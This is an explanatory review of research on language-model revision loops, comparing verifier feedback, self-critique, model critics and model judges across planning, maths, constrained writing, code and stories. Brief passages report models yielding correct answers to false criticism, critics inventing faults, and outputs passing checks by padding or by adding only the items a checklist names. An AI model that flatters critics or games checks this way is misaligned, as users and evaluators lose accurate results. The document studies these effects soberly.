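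In three versions of the loop, GPT-4 could see its earlier answers and received feedback from a sound verifier. The verifier returned only "wrong" in one version, the first error in another and every error in the third. In the plain-retry version, GPT-4 received the same question 15 times with no feedback and no memory of its earlier answers, and the verifier picked out a correct answer if there was one. In another version, GPT-4 checked its own answers. The loops with feedback also ran for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

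| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | 15 plain retries | Pass or fail only | First error | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 28 | 36 | 38 | – |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 55 | 68 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocks World | 4 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Self-checking did worst in graph colouring and Mystery Blocks World because GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, including 113 of 118 correct colourings. The loop kept discarding correct answers until it ran out of rounds. In Blocks World, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans, self-checking helped, though much less than a sound verifier did.

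In three of the four domains, retrying accounts for most or all of the gain. Plain retrying beat every form of feedback in those three when the number of retries was raised to 25. Each retry also uses fewer tokens than a round of feedback, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failed answer. Retrying still solved far fewer graphs than the retry formula predicts. By that formula, 15 independent attempts at 16% each would have solved 93% of the graphs, but retrying solved only 40% because some graphs were much harder than others.

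Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of detail in the feedback made very little difference. That holds for three domains, but in Blocks World, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. With 100 problems per domain, a gap of three or four points may be chance, but a gap of 27 almost certainly isn't. A likely reason is that the Blocks World message points to a local repair, such as first moving the block on top, whereas recolouring one point in a graph often creates a clash elsewhere.

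Later experiments also found some benefit from detailed feedback. On calendar scheduling with GPT-4o-mini, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues got consistently lower scores with pass-or-fail feedback than with a full list of faults, though reporting only the first fault worked about as well as the full list. *GraphInstruct* (2026) had the same model generate graphs to a specification, with three rounds in every condition. Quality rose from 0.749 without verification to 0.795 with pass-or-fail feedback and about 0.81 with a full report on each broken constraint, so pass-or-fail feedback gave about three quarters of the gain. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), where models furnished 3D rooms, people passed more of the layouts made with detailed feedback than of those made with pass-or-fail feedback, and the loop needed fewer rounds. That verifier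 combined weak model-based checks, though, so its feedback was not exact.

Checks can also help by narrowing the writer model's options, so that it doesn't have to keep track of what to avoid. When the checks rejected a room on the travel task, Gundawar and colleagues tried deleting that room from the options in the next prompt. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21% to 36%, but GPT-4o-mini's barely changed.

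### Exact checks on prose

Plans and colourings are a long way from an email. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, brought exact verifiers to ordinary text by testing 19 models on three families of constraints, with 480 cases in each:

- **Exact length.** The text must have exactly the requested number of words, between 10 and 500, and keep three to five given words or phrases. The report gives the current count, the target, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases.
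- **Lexical.** Given words must appear, or must stand at given positions or at the ends of given sentences.
- **Compositional.** The text must have a set number of sentences and also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

Each model wrote a first draft and could then revise it up to eight times. After each failure, it received a report of all remaining violations, based on the same rules that determined success. A human-written text had met each set of requirements, so none was impossible. Wrong or incomplete feedback therefore could not explain a failed revision.

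The averages over the three families ran from 17.4% to 99.8%. These are the results for eight of the 19 models, in percent:

| Model | Length, first draft | Length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
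| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two strongest models now almost always pass checks of this kind within a few rounds of revision, but they still need the verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about three of its 1,440 cases, yet only 5% of its first drafts had the right length.

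Plain retrying can't explain the length results. Nine independent drafts (the first and eight more) at 5.2% each would include a correct one at most 38% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99.6%. So most of the gain here came from the explanation, unlike in graph colouring. A model told to delete seven words has little left to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate also rose, from 29% of the remaining cases in the first revision to 75% in the fourth, probably because the remaining corrections were getting smaller.

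Among models lower in the table, size predicts performance poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beat Qwen3 32B by almost 50 points on length. How well a model acts on feedback also depends on the type of constraint. Llama 3.1 70B finished 45 points ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus on length but 22 points behind it on lexical constraints.

### What writers do with a correct report

Perhaps the weaker models simply started from worse drafts. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave different models identical first drafts on 240 of the length cases. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama met all the requirements in 76% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 34%, Qwen3 14B in 17% and GLM-4 9B in 13%. From GLM's own drafts, GLM succeeded in 8% and Llama in 85%. The gaps must therefore come from the revising. (Each model kept its usual chat format, so the comparison is between models as people actually run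 them, and part of the gap may be due to the format.)

A second experiment looked at single revisions. The researchers kept a draft fixed and varied only the target word count, so that the change requested in the report, $c$, was an increase or decrease of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. If $a$ is the change the model made, a perfect reviser has $a=c$ every time. Plotting the median $a$ against $c$ gives a response curve for each model.

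The curves differed a lot between models, but each model's curve was similar on a second set of texts. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero for every request from cutting ten words to adding twenty. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to delete words and add too little when asked to add them. Post-training had a strong effect, but it varied between models. It raised the share of edits that went in the right direction from 31% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 39% to 47% for Qwen3 8B, where half of the post-trained model's revisions left the word count unchanged.

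A model with a good curve can still miss the length requirements. Gemma 2 9B's median edits stayed fairly close to the requests, but it met the requirements in only 30% of cases. Individual edits can vary widely even when the median is right, and the verifier accepts only the exact count. The curves are also of limited value for predicting behaviour in real loops. Using each model's own curve instead of a shared one reduced the average prediction error from 17.5 words to 15.5. For six of the nine models tested, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

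Predicting no change works partly because models that fail tend to stop changing their drafts. At some point, the model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft in 85% of failed length cases, 79% of failed lexical cases and 90% of failed compositional cases. About half or more of the failures in each family ended with three identical drafts in a row, even though the report listed exactly what was still wrong. The 12 smaller models ran without random sampling, which makes repetition more likely. But when three of them were checked on 60 cases with sampling turned on, their ranking didn't change and their success rates stayed fairly similar.

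Among length cases still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repeats were much less likely to succeed later. Repetition might prevent the model from succeeding, or models might just repeat themselves on cases they can't solve. Jiang and colleagues tested the first possibility by deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and report. On 83 stuck drafts, Llama 3.1 8B produced something new 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose only from 11% to 22%. GLM-4 9B's success rate rose from 3% to 8%. On other tasks and models, clearing the history sometimes made repetition worse.

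More rounds did little for most of the stuck cases. The researchers continued 144 failures to as many as 32 revisions, and 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B. A repeated draft is therefore a sensible signal to stop the loop or hand the draft to another writer. The swaps with identical drafts suggest that a new writer could help a great deal, although they used first drafts, not drafts on which a model was already stuck.

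### What a pass leaves open

None of these scores measures the quality of the text. In the length family, 50 unrelated words pass if the target is 50 and the required phrases are among them. Jiang and colleagues say that they did not measure subjective quality or whether a revision keeps the meaning of the draft.

They did apply stricter automatic checks afterwards to two of the models. Requiring the text to keep all its named entities lowered Llama 3.1 70B's success on length only from 88% to 85%. Requiring no increase in contradictions between neighbouring sentences, as measured by an automatic detector, lowered it to 42%. This drop doesn't establish that revision made the texts less coherent, because a detector's score that merely fluctuated at random would also go up about half the time. Finding out would require readers' judgments, or at least a measure of how large the increases were.

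The stopping rule adds to the problem. If the writer reaches the target by adding an empty sentence, the loop ends and that sentence stays in the draft.

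## Experiments with model critics where the right answer is known

On a maths problem, experimenters can withhold the answer key and have a model critic check the solution. They can then record how often the critic misses an error, how often it objects to a correct answer, and how the writer responds in each case. The first careful experiments of this kind gave discouraging results. They also showed that some earlier experiments with more encouraging results had used the answer key in the revision loop.

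### The answer key in the stopping rule

By 2023 several papers had reported large gains from asking a model to review its own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran two of these methods and found that both used the answer key to decide when to stop. The loop ended if an answer was right, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. This stopping rule can't be used outside an experiment, because nobody has the answer key.

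Huang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without the key. The model answered, wrote a review of its answer, and answered again with the review in view, for at most two rounds. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model and task | First answer | Key stops the loop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
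| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The rise from 75.8% to 89.7% looks impressive, but guessing would nearly match it. Each common-sense question has five options. A program that knows only that its last answer was wrong, and picks at random among the options it hasn't tried, repairs a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. That is half of them, which gives

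$$75.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 24.2 = 87.9.$$

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score fell to 38%. It was prompted to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some, and the wrong options in this test tend to look plausible. With more neutral prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's score on school maths fell less, from 91.5% to between 88% and 91%. The smallest of these drops, half a point, is one question out of 200 and may be due to chance. GPT-3.5's much larger drop, on 1,221 questions, can't be due to chance.

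Some earlier gains came from a weak first prompt. One task in the original Self-Refine experiments was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear, but the critique prompt asked about missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-3.5, self-refinement raised the share of concepts covered from 53% to 61%. When they added the word "all" to the first prompt, first drafts covered 82%, and self-refinement lowered this to 75%.

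Another problem is the number of answers the model has to generate. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. With three copies and two rounds of revision, debate produced nine answers per question and scored 83.0% on school maths. Drawing nine independent answers and taking the most common one scored 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and turned such objections into rules for a fair test. They separated three questions that papers had often run together:

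1. Can a model improve its own best answer with no new information?
2. Can it do so with outside information?
3. Does the loop beat other uses of the same compute?

Testing a system that searches the web only while criticising a draft can't settle the second question, because the system could have searched before writing the draft. Answering the third requires a comparison with equal compute, which many papers left out.

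Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that models can correct their own answers on general tasks using only their own feedback. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, and after fine-tuning on a large set of examples, often more than 100,000. It also worked on the few tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question. They concluded that feedback was the bottleneck, because models could use a reliable critique but could seldom write one about their own work.

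### Finding a fault and fixing it

That conclusion drew on an experiment that had tested the two abilities separately. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) first asked models to find the mistake in a chain of reasoning. The models generally struggled, even when the mistake was unambiguous. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was and had them redo the work, accuracy rose on all five tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble locating the error in a student's solution, even when given the correct solution.

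A model can correct a wrong answer without finding the error, by solving the problem again. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that a Claude model detected only 10% of its own errors but corrected 29% of them when asked to reconsider, and 61% over several rounds. When the model was also given its own guess about where the error was, the 29% fell to 13%. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 27% to 16% in the same way. These drops suggest that giving a model a wrong guess about the error's location is worse than giving it no guess.

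Re-solving also makes it hard to tell whether a critique caused an improvement. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a particular misconception and then gave them feedback. The stronger models usually switched to the correct answer even when the feedback addressed a different misconception. An experiment that compares good criticism with no criticism may therefore measure only the effect of a second attempt, so an irrelevant critique is a better control.

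The content of a critique can still matter. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models jointly evaluated worked solutions and flagged 877 of them, 372 with a wrong final answer and 505 with a right one. The writer then tried again, seeing either only the locations of the suspect steps or the locations and a fuller critique. With locations alone, it repaired 39.2% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5.3% of the right ones. With the fuller critique, it repaired 48.7% and spoiled 3.6%. The writer got a second attempt in both cases, so the difference has to come from what the critique contained.

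### RefineBench

Most of this work used maths and short questions. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also tests long answers. It has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including Korean university essay questions, essays from the California bar exam, and mathematics and statistics. Each problem has a checklist averaging 9.9 yes-or-no items. Models mostly drafted these items from a reference answer, and the researchers then edited them. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the items and judged 96% appropriate.

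A writer gives a first answer and can revise it up to four times. GPT-4.1 marks each version on every item, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. This measure is strict, because a writer with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten items would pass only about 35% of problems.

The researchers tested 34 models. In self-refinement, the writer could stop whenever it judged its answer good enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score, 31.3%, up from 29.5%. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. No model gained more than 2.6 points overall, though Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 on the law questions. In guided refinement, where the writer learned which items it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and most of the larger models passed 90% or came fairly close. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%.

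Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that models can fix faults but struggle to identify them. A further test with two of the models refines this conclusion. In that test, the writer received the whole checklist between drafts but no verdicts, so it still had to identify which items it had failed.

| What the writer saw between drafts | Llama 3.1 70B, final pass rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro, final pass rate |
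|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The items it had failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

The checklist alone accounts for 44.5 of the 63.4 points between the top and bottom rows for Gemini, or about 70%, and for 67% of the gap for Llama. So most of what looks like an inability to find faults comes from not knowing what the examiner wanted, and the models could find many of their own omissions once they knew the standard. Leaving out a point the marker happened to expect is a different kind of mistake from adding up three gifts wrongly, and a law student is unlikely to discover the omission by rereading the essay.

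One objection to the result for guided refinement is that the feedback names the same items that GPT-4.1 then scores. If an item requires the answer to discuss a certain exception, Claude Opus 4.1 can pass by adding a sentence about it. An item derived from a reference answer may even contain part of the solution. If this objection is right, 98.4% measures how well Claude Opus 4.1 follows instructions and gives little evidence of whether its answers improved in ways the list doesn't cover.

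To imitate users who give incomplete feedback, Lee, Kim and colleagues told the writer about only half of the checklist. Writers handled the items in that half well but still struggled with the rest. The objection therefore seems largely right, since the benefit of guided revision didn't extend beyond what the feedback named. This may not matter much in mathematics, where an answer that meets every item of a good checklist is probably correct, but an essay can meet every item and still be poor.

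The small gains in self-refinement don't have this problem, because nothing leaked to the writer. But they may understate the improvement, since a writer that made its essay clearer without adding a listed point would get no credit.

A drop in reasoning after the first answer may partly explain why unaided revision did so little. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn. In a printed example from its third turn, it mostly confirms that its earlier answer is consistent and doesn't look for another approach. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it was allowed to reason for longer, but gained no more from turn to turn than it did with less reasoning.

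### Critics that have seen the answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a critic that was given the correct answer and had to explain the writer's error without revealing that answer. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, also received the worked solution, if there was one, and all the writer's earlier attempts. A filter masked the final answer wherever the critique stated it. The writers were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7, and the process ran for up to ten rounds. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so scores couldn't fall.

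The writers improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared their accuracy with the ceiling a writer would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that ceiling on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Detailed critiques did help. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with them and 46.7% when told only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight problems out of 30. On GPQA the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. But GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected option would reach 100% by its fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues noticed that models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told these were wrong.

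To find out why errors persisted, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the Claude models' remaining failures on four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to the writer's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The researchers call this "feedback resistance", a label that covers both writers that ignore good advice and writers that try to follow it but lack the skill. Lack of skill is a plausible cause on competition maths, where a writer can know which step failed and still have most of the problem left to solve.

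Resistance was unrelated to the writer's confidence in its first answer, the familiarity of the subject, or the number of reasoning steps. Raising the randomness of the writer's output barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but the models still fell short of the ceiling. Different models got stuck on different questions, which is another reason to hand a stuck draft to a new writer.

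The critiques in RefineBench told the writer more about how to repair the answer than those in *Feedback Friction*, which may be why these results seem to conflict with RefineBench's 98.4%. A failed checklist item often tells the writer what to add, while in *Feedback Friction* the writer had to work out the masked answer. Exact checks can also leave much of the repair to the writer. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools under many constraints, a program reported each violation in detail, but most models repaired only some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the others.

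### Critics that invent faults

A critic may have a low false acceptance rate only because it objects to everything, so its complaints need checking too. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI checked a critic's complaints about code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. To keep out the easiest bugs, the contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three tries. The researchers then tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained on human ratings of critiques.

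Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to shorter reviews, and secondarily to unfamiliar software libraries and difficult bugs. They don't claim that the reviewers were the best available.

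Inserting a known bug lets researchers check whether a critic finds it, but contractors had to judge whether the critic's other complaints were true. The contractors found that the models invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but still often.

A critic that misses fewer real problems tends to report more false ones. CriticGPT could generate 28 critiques of a program and keep the one with the highest score, which included a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real problems but also contained more false ones. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems.

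McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and, in 24% of cases, agreed that there was a serious problem and lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers found such problems in 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading a critique can sway a reviewer.

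People could delete CriticGPT's false critiques, but in a writer-critic loop critiques go straight to the writer. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect of false complaints by telling a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model gave up 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. By the repair-and-spoil formula, such complaints would raise accuracy only for a writer that was right less than about a fifth of the time. The damage was greatest after a stage of training on preferences between answers.

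### Do the older findings still hold?

Current models can sometimes improve their answers by revising them unaided, so "cannot self-correct" is too strong. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* pooled results from five models and found that unaided revision raised scores on every benchmark it used. The gains were largest on SAT puzzles, where Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Answers to these puzzles are easy to check, and Kamoi and colleagues had already treated such tasks as a separate class. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained only 1.4 points on the open-ended questions of a hard reasoning benchmark.

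Some of the gains are less solid than they look. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of all the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, losing 77% of the answers it had first got right. These questions have at least five options, and the exam's makers chose ones that earlier models had failed, so a score of 11% is probably no better than guessing, and at that level almost any change of answer can help.

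Older and smaller models still show the original problem. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* covered 29 models with downloadable weights. One round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on school maths and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The wording of the revision prompt made a difference, as it had in 2023. When 11 models were tested on BoolQ with five different prompts, every prompt lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and the more forceful ones lowered it more.

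The same study's largest gain on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 17% to 43%, should be read with caution. The model normally solves most of these problems, so its low first score probably reflects how the experiment was set up. Weak first answers also inflated the results for self-refinement in 2023.

In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other small commercial models revised their own code over ten rounds to make it more efficient. Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose linearly throughout. Huang and colleagues give efficient code as an example of a requirement that belongs in the first prompt. If the models were asked for efficiency only in the request to revise, then here too a better first prompt might produce the same gain at lower cost.

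These results don't settle whether self-refinement is worth the extra computation. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* compared revised answers with first answers, but not with a majority vote over the same number of attempts, which had outperformed debate. Researchers seem to have moved on from unaided self-correction. Chen and colleagues found that papers on it have become rare, and that nearly all new systems base their critiques on something outside the model, such as running the code or looking up a source.

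When a model writes a warm email, there is often no right answer to check it against. The most similar task in these experiments is Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. No single clue is right, because many are reasonable. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, but the other four models scored slightly higher after revising.

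## Writing loops scored by other models

Stories and emails have no answer key, and paying people to read thousands of drafts is expensive. Most experiments with writer-critic loops on open-ended text therefore use a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares the finished texts. Most of these experiments report that revision helped. How strongly they support that conclusion depends on what the researchers compared the revised text with and which model did the scoring.

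### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) popularised self-refinement. The method requires no extra training, only separate prompts for drafting, feedback and revision. The prompts include worked examples of specific feedback, such as a comment explaining which part of a program is slow and why. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the model's context, and the loop runs for up to four rounds.

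The researchers tried it on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. These are the results for GPT-4, in percent:

| Task | Measure | First draft | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a dialogue | Preference between the two | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference between the two | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference between the two | 30.4 | 56.0 |
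| Making code readable | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 given concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School maths | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the variable names. The other three measures were automatic.

In the dialogue task, the judge chose the refined reply 74.6% of the time and the first draft 25.4%. Two equally good versions would have scored 50% each, so the 49-point difference is not comparable to a 49-point rise on a test. In sentiment reversal, the two figures add up to 40%, so 60% of the comparisons had no winner. The paper's average gain of about 20 points combines these preference differences with rises in accuracy.

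The maths score hardly changed, while preferences shifted a lot. Models may be better at spotting a dull reply than a wrong sum. A preference is also easier to shift than a count of correct answers, because the refined draft only has to look better. Weak first drafts may have contributed too, as Huang and colleagues found for the task with the given concepts.

Madaan and colleagues made two checks that many later studies left out. They compared outputs themselves, blind, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human choices 82% of the time for sentiment reversal, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms. They also compared the refined output with four independent first drafts, and people still preferred the refined one, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

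### Peer reviewers, editors and tailored rubrics

Later systems had one or more separate models write the criticism. In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model, each with its own persona, such as "Futuristic Writer", write science-fiction stories of about 300 words. The copies comment on each other's drafts, and then each revises its own story without seeing the others' revisions. The system hides the revisions because people in brainstorming groups tend to converge on each other's ideas, and models that keep reading each other's drafts may do the same.

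GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including character depth and world-building. With Llama 3.2 3B as the writer, single drafts averaged 3.5 across the criteria and stories from LLM Review averaged 4.0. A version that let the writers read each other's evolving drafts, which LLM Review does not allow, averaged 3.8.

LLM Review may have raised the average score mostly by improving stories that would otherwise have failed. Its stories' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with about 1.1 for single drafts. A writer that scored 4 on 85% of the prompts and 1 on the other 15% would have nearly the same average and spread as the single drafts. Li and colleagues don't give the full distribution, but if it looks like this, the loop did little for a typical story. Discarding the failures and generating new ones might have worked as well.

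A comparison with best-of-n would have tested this, but the study doesn't include one. LLM Review uses about nine times as much compute as a single draft, so the natural baseline is the best of nine drafts. The extra compute also weakens another result, that a 1B model with LLM Review (3.7) beat a single draft from the 3B model (3.5), because the 1B model with LLM Review used roughly three times as much compute as the 3B model.

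Nine students rated stories on the same criteria. Their averages, between 3.9 and 4.0, almost matched GPT-4o's, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.69 across stories. This supports using GPT-4o to judge these stories. But the students read only stories from LLM Review, so their ratings don't show whether those stories were better than single drafts.

In the story loop of Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, the editor that gives the advice also gives the score. The stories are for children aged three to six, who place tiles on a board to choose a hero, a place, a mood, an object and an activity. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, writes the story. An editor model then scores how well it uses each chosen element and explains the score, and the writer tries again. With about 1,000 combinations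 of tiles, the average scores were as follows, in percent:

| Editor | First story | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 82 | 86 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 82 | 83 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 79 | 85 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 81 | 84 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 81 | 84 | 86 |

Every editor's scores rose, and the first critique brought the largest gain. But the five editors' average scores for the same first stories ranged from 65 to 79. The choice of editor made a difference of up to 14 points, which is larger than the improvement that three of the five recorded over the whole loop.

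The prompt may also have pushed the scores up. From the second story on, it includes the previous version, the editor's evaluation of that version, and a question about whether the new story is an improvement. If the previous version scored 74, this context could lead the editor to score the new one higher even if it is no better. Submitting the old story again, labelled as a revision, would measure this effect.

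Some of the improvement is probably real. A small model can easily leave out the black dress that a child chose, and whether the story contains it is nearly a matter of fact. Two professional story writers and a designer of the game looked at some of the stories and thought the loop had improved their coherence and use of the tiles. Valdivia and Burelli call the scores a synthetic measure that needs testing against the opinions of teachers and children.

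Average scores can hide revisions that make an answer worse. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) counted them. Its system writes a rubric tailored to each answer's weaknesses. For each criterion, it produces a score, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. GPT-5 compared the old and new answers on that criterion and rated 73% of the rewrites better, 20% equal and 7% worse.

The answers are solutions to maths and reasoning problems, so they are only loosely comparable to stories. GPT-5 also wrote the examples on which Du and colleagues trained the system, and it might well rate rewrites in its own style more highly. The count of damaged answers is probably too low, because each comparison covers only the criterion that the rewrite was meant to improve. A rewrite that makes an explanation clearer but drops a necessary step still counts as a success on clarity.

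Training made less difference than the system's design suggests. Ministral 3 14B, with no special training, improved 74% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 32B made fewer than 5% worse. Mistral 7B improved 57% and made 27% worse, so the risk that revision will worsen an answer depends heavily on which model does it.

### Revising without feedback and scoring without revising

As with maths problems, some of the gain from revision may come from the second attempt rather than the critic's advice. In a rough comparison from Du and colleagues' results, a version of the system that saw the criterion and rewrote the answer with no score, reason or suggestion improved 62% of answers, while the full system improved 74%. *Self-Refine* included a similar test with acronyms, in which revision scored 48.0 without feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback. The advice helped in both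 cases but accounted for the smaller part of the result.

*Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports a more careful version of this comparison, using research ideas. GPT-4o read the title and abstract of a computer science paper, proposed a follow-up paper, and revised its proposal twice. In one condition, a second GPT-4o call reviewed the proposal, judging whether it was a genuine follow-up or a rephrasing and giving advice of at most 80 words on how to strengthen it. In the control condition, the only instruction between drafts was to "write an improved version".

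The experiment measured how far each idea moved from the original paper. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the texts are about the same thing. Over 150 papers, the ideas began at a similarity of 0.766 to their source. After two revisions, similarity fell to 0.722 in the control condition, which gave only an instruction to improve, and to 0.703 with the reviewer's comments. The instruction alone therefore produced more than two thirds as much change as the reviewer's comments. Papers that later cited the source were further away, at 0.620.

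The extra effect of the comments was small but held up. It was 0.018 in the first sample and 0.023 in 150 new papers. With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, revision without feedback accounted for only about two fifths of the change, so the comments mattered more there. (The predictions about reviewer feedback were preregistered. The control condition's registration entered the project's records together with its results, but the replication was registered in advance.)

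Aguilar Martín also tested whether the comments moved the ideas towards what researchers later published, because an idea further from its source isn't necessarily better. Revealing the title of one later paper did move the ideas that way, so the measure could detect useful information. The reviewer's comments added an estimated 13% of that effect, but the confidence interval ran from −32% to 46%, so they may have had no effect.

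In another condition, GPT-4o received a score after each draft for how similar its idea was to the closest real follow-up, with the instruction to get closer. Its ideas ended up slightly less similar. Barto's point about critics in reinforcement learning applies here, since a score doesn't indicate which changes would raise it. Showing the model all its earlier attempts with their scores hardly helped either.

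A judge can also change its score when the text hasn't changed. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) measured this with 984 papers submitted to the main reviewing system for computational linguistics. One model, Qwen3.6 35B, reviewed each paper, gave it an overall score and edited it in response to its own review, for ten rounds. The model also rescored the unedited papers ten times.

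| | Scored higher at the end | Same | Scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of review and editing | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| No editing, only new scores | 27% | 45% | 28% |

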